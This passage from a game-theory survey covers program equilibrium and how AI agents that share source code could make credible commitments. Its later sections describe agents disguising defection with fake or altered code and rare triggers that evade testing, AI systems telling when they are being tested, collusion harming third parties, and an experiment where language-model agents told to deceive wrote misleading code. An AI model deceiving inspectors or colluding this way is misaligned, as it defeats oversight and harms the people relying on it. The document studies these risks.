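Block and Levine's players respond to signals about each other's rules, not to the rules themselves. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, proved that no game can allow every possible rule and also make every rule fully observable. Suppose a set S contained every rule that assigns an action, cooperate or defect, to each rule in S. Define a new rule that responds to each rule s in S with the opposite of the action s assigns to itself. The new rule differs from every s in its response to s, so it is not in S, which contradicts the assumption that S contained every such rule. Bachi and colleagues make the same point by counting. There are always more ways of responding to a set of rules than there are rules in the set, so three rules allow eight patterns of cooperating and defecting.

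Every model therefore has to leave something out. Tennenholtz allows only programs in his language, and Kalai and colleagues restrict how devices can respond to one another. This weakens the version of the observability objection that faults real commitments for falling short of a standard no model could meet.

Wärneryd allows every rule but limits what players see. Each learns only which of a few classes the other's rule belongs to. With two classes, a rule consists of two letters, the first for its action against class 1 and the second for its action against class 2. CD, for example, cooperates with class 1 and defects against class 2. The table shows what a player earns against an opponent who uses CD under two ways of sorting the rules, with the running payoffs in place of Wärneryd's own:

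| Player's rule | Class 1 contains only CD | Class 1 contains CC and CD |
|---|---|---|
| **CD** | 5 | 5 |
| **CC** | 0 | 5 |
| **DC** | 1 | 1 |
| **DD** | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases. In the left column, CD works like the copy-matching program. In the right column, CD cannot distinguish a copy of itself from CC, which cooperates with everyone, but it doesn't need to. Wärneryd concludes that players need to know "what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator", not exactly which rule the opponent uses. Stray spaces in a program's text would not matter if programs were sorted this way.

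But the sorting has to be correct. If a single DD rule ended up in class 1, it would earn 6 against CD and destroy the equilibrium. Wärneryd assumes the sorting is correct, although no algorithm can sort all possible programs by behaviour. The right-hand arrangement is also vulnerable because CC does as well as CD. Nothing stops players from drifting towards CC, and DD earns 6 against it.

With more classes, Wärneryd obtains an approximate folk theorem. For any finite two-player game and any feasible payoffs above both players' minmax payoffs, some arrangement of classes has an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to these. In the game with fighting options, where whoever stays in while the other gives way gets 10, three classes per player are enough for an equilibrium in which each averages 5. Each player picks at random between two rules, each in its own class. If both pick their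 first rule or both pick their second, the copier gives way; otherwise the trend setter does. Neither player can change the odds by favoring one of these rules. All other rules go into the third class. One of the two equilibrium rules answers this class with style A and the other with style B, so a deviator faces each style half the time.

In this construction, players can see too much. Because each equilibrium rule is alone in its class, a deviator can tell which style of punishment is coming and adapt to it, raising the deviator's payoff from 2 to 3. This is still below 5, but it would make deviation profitable in an equilibrium that gave each player only 2.5, so Wärneryd's proof has a gap. Putting rules that differ only in their punishments into the same class closes the gap, because the punishments then stay private, like the fall-back actions of Kalai and colleagues.

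### When deviators can disguise themselves

The condition q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5 assumes that every deviation carries the same risk of detection. But a deviator would choose the rule that is hardest to detect, so the relevant q is the lowest among all profitable deviations. If some defecting rule, such as an undetectable one, sets off the alarm no more often than an honest rule does, then q is at most p and the condition fails for every p below 1.

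Random checks can keep q up if all of the code is open to inspection. Block and Levine imagine a program that compares randomly chosen lines of the other program's text with its own. If a deviator needs to change only one line out of 1,000, the program must compare 200 lines to reach a detection rate of 0.2. In a ten-round game, 24 lines would be enough.

They also point out that writing a program that looks the same but behaves differently is "not costless". If a perfect disguise costs k, a disguised defector gets 6 − k, so when there are no false alarms, cooperation survives if k is at least 1. In general, k has to be at least 1 + 4p − 5q, so a lower cost can be enough if the disguise sometimes fails. For example, with no false alarms (p = 0) and a detection rate of q = 0.1, k only has to be 0.5.

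Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman studied costly deception in a 2014 working paper, but Block and Levine's two summaries of the result contradict each other. In their 2015 paper, they write that the range of equilibrium payoffs may expand if deception is costly enough. In their 2016 paper, they write that a folk theorem holds if the cost is low enough. The calculation above supports the 2015 summary. The cost must also rise with the total gain available from deception, since a one-time cost of 1 won't deter a player who can use the same disguise in a thousand games.

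When conditional cooperation is an equilibrium, so is mutual defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (2001) asked which would last in a population where players usually copy the most successful strategy in use. Players occasionally copy someone at random and, much more rarely, introduce a new strategy. In a large population, a strategy prevails in the long run if it does better than each rival whenever at least half the players use it and the rest use that rival.

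When players recognise their own kind perfectly, cooperation prevails. When recognition is noisy, it must be more accurate for cooperation to prevail than to be an equilibrium. In the running example, suppose half the population cooperates conditionally and half always defects, with false-alarm rate p and detection rate q. Conditional cooperators average 5 − 4p against each other and q against defectors. Defectors average 6 − 5q against conditional cooperators and 1 against each other. Conditional cooperation does better when q > 1/3 + 2p/3. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the detection rate must exceed 0.4, compared with 0.28 for an equilibrium. Between 0.28 and 0.4, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium, but a population that starts evenly split ends up defecting.

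The published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), finds that long-run outcomes become more efficient as the information becomes more accurate. But some information can be worse than none. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, a trading game, players can also give up some of their own payoff to harm each other. At intermediate accuracy, they end up refusing to trade with those who seem similar and harming those who seem different.

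Levine and Pesendorfer also consider a strategy that can pass for any other without lowering the player's payoff. Once it is available, every strategy that survives in the long run plays the action that reduces the player's own payoff least, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. This happens even if players can recognise all the other strategies perfectly.

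## What does this mean for AI agents that share source code?

Software agents seem well suited to program equilibrium because they consist of files that their owners could show each other. But Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that a shared computer runs those files, and two companies whose agents meet over the internet don't have one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that each owner still has to show that the shared code really governs the agent's behaviour.

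### What a shared file leaves open

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) mentions two simple ways to cheat. An owner can make a defector pass for a cooperator by sending fake source code, or by sending the real code and changing it afterwards.

An agent may learn very little from another agent's file, even if it is the right one. A copy-matching program's rule fits on one line, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which can be read as a rule. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each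 other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

The other side could test the agent instead of reading its code, but tests easily miss a rare defection. Suppose the agent defects on one input in a million, including the one it will face. An examiner who picks inputs at random needs about 223,000 tests for a 20% chance of catching it, the lowest detection rate that sustains cooperation in the running example. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to tell that they are being tested. Simulating an agent has the same weakness, and Kovařík and colleagues expect agents to become harder to fool as they grow more capable.

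### Proving which program is running

Special hardware can guard against fake and altered files. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or tamper with. Remote attestation lets the hardware prove to an outsider which code it is running. For an AI model, the outsider can check a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. The paper cites a performance loss of no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

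Agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves can compare fingerprints to confirm that they are identical, so neither owner has to publish any code. The devices of Kalai and colleagues similarly check only whether two plans match. The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the decision, including the model's instructions, because the same network may cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. The owner must also be unable to replace the agent's move.

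Attestation is less useful when the agents differ. It proves that a particular file is running, but not what the file will do. It also depends on secure hardware, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by measuring timing and memory use. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge attestations.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses cryptographic proofs that an agent ran the program its owner reported. At the time, these proofs worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. The usual alternative was to monitor agents and penalise cheating afterwards, which fails when an agent gains more from cheating once than it loses to the penalty. Owners could also ask a mediator to inspect their agents in private, but the mediator could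 take a bribe to misreport what it found, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Independently developed agents will rarely be exact copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only a single noisy number that measures how different they are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might infer their similarity from having been built with the same code.

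Their simplest example includes the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner chooses a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise. The noise is drawn separately for each agent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and neither agent ever sees a difference above 1, so both always cooperate and each gets 5.

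Now suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 0.5. The gap is now d, so both agents see numbers that are higher by d:

- Player 2's agent still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates with probability 1 − d.
- Player 1's agent has a lower threshold as well as a higher number, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d.

In this game, a player gains 5 if the other cooperates and 1 from defecting, and the payoff is the sum of these gains. Player 1 therefore averages 5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 reduces the payoff to 4.7. Larger cuts reduce it further, and raising the threshold above 1 only makes the other agent less cooperative, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

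There are worse equilibria too. If both thresholds are 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time and the players average 3. If both are 0 or less, the agents always defect.

Cooperation survives the noise because an owner cannot make the agent more selfish without making it look more different. A defector that could keep the gap at 0 would get 6. The model rules this out by assuming the number is credible, so whoever calculates it must be able to detect a disguised defector.

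Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any individually rational pair of strategies, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium outcome. The measure can be 0 if the agents are exactly the agreed pair and 1 otherwise, which is close to copy-matching. Because they choose the measure to suit the outcome, the theorem doesn't show which outcomes a more natural measure would support.

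It even allows very unequal outcomes. In the running example, one agent could always cooperate while the other does so only 30% of the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 5.7. A second theorem shows that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff, provided that the measure treats both players alike and rates exact copies as the most similar, among other conditions. An equilibrium is best in this sense if no other available equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

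### Learning to cooperate

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether small neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. Starting from random weights, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A network benefits from cooperating with similar agents only if the other network does the same, so neither would benefit from starting alone.

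The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar agents and defect against different ones. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but cooperated less once they began adjusting to each other.

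*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) found a similar starting problem in a model where agents have full access to each other's parameters. Each agent has an adjustable parameter, and its chance of cooperating depends on its own parameter plus γ times the other's. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time. If one adjusts its parameter to cooperate 1 percentage point more often, the other cooperates γ percentage points more often. In the running example, the first agent loses 0.01 from its own extra cooperation and gains 0.05γ from the other's, so learning moves towards cooperation when γ is above 0.2.

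In that version, γ is fixed in advance. Todorov and colleagues also let the agents learn how strongly to respond to each other. The agents reached high payoffs when each one's response to the other's parameter started at 1.5 times its response to its own. When both responses started at zero, the agents did not reliably learn to cooperate. An owner who wants agents to cooperate may therefore have to build in some responsiveness before they start learning.

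### How much transparency do programs need?

Duclaux and colleagues (2026) simulated programs that receive varying amounts of information about each other. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the cooperator scored −1. The eight available programs included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, the proof searcher that Critch and colleagues studied, and a variant that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect.

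As in the theorem on undetectable deviations, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the code. The belief gives more weight to programs similar to the true opponent, either in behavior or in code. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Caution is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

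Full cooperation becomes possible at a sharp threshold. The table gives the thresholds when similarity is based on behaviour. The last column converts each one into the number of equally likely opponents that would leave the same uncertainty:

| Caution | Transparency needed | Equivalent number of possible opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
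| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

When similarity is based on code, the threshold at a caution level of 0.5 is only 0.07, but complete caution again requires full transparency.

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. When caution is 0.8 and transparency is 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. When transparency rises to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at all levels of transparency, but no simulated population reaches it when transparency is above the threshold.

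These figures are specific to eight toy programs. Players could deviate only by choosing another of the eight, and nobody wrote a program to impersonate a cooperator. The exact thresholds also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic concerning the length of certain proofs. If the opposite is true, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

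The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their information. In the behaviour-based version, all eight programs act differently from one another, so whenever transparency is above 0, the true opponent has the highest probability in a program's belief. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely opponent would then always be right. The simulated programs instead add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution level. Better programs might therefore cooperate at much lower transparency.

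Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency can support. More information helps programs detect cheating, but it also changes what they respond to. The researchers treat mutual cooperation in these simulations as collusion because agents that cooperate can harm third parties, such as people who rely on one AI system to report another's misconduct.

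### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read programs without searching for proofs, though their interpretation is only approximate. Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code, which a language model then interprets and responds to. They tested the method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, so their results provide little evidence about how it would handle an opponent trying to deceive it.

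Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models predict what a program will do. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when all names in the code were scrambled. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

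An error rate of 12% would be low enough for cooperation if it carried over to real opponents. A reader that misjudged both honest and cheating programs at that rate would have a detection rate of 0.88, far above the 0.296 that the running example requires. But people wrote the test programs to play the game, not to fool a language model, so average accuracy overstates the protection against real opponents.

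In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs themselves. In each of ten runs, agents based on Kimi K2 played ten matches against each other. Before each match, every agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new Python program. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Each match was either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

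One group of agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, a second to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use misleading code regularly, but they did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate competition over time, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents.

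The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted, and only 9.9% of the later programs did not respond to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules that reward cooperation and punish defection in earlier rounds. These rules work without reading code, so the experiment provides little evidence that language models can sustain cooperation in a game played only once.

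### Costly simulation and private information

Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if one player can pay to simulate the other. In their example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI, which will either earn each side $25,000 or steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money at home. If a perfect simulation costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts the company without checking the rest of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because Alice would otherwise have no reason to pay for the simulation. Simulation can also hurt both sides. If it would let one business partner learn the other's bank password, the other may refuse to work together.

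Shared code may also expose secrets. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, one country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that reveal private information only to devices committed to the agreed plan. They prove a folk theorem showing that such devices make efficient outcomes possible even when players start with secrets. AI agents could implement this by placing copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything the other agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.
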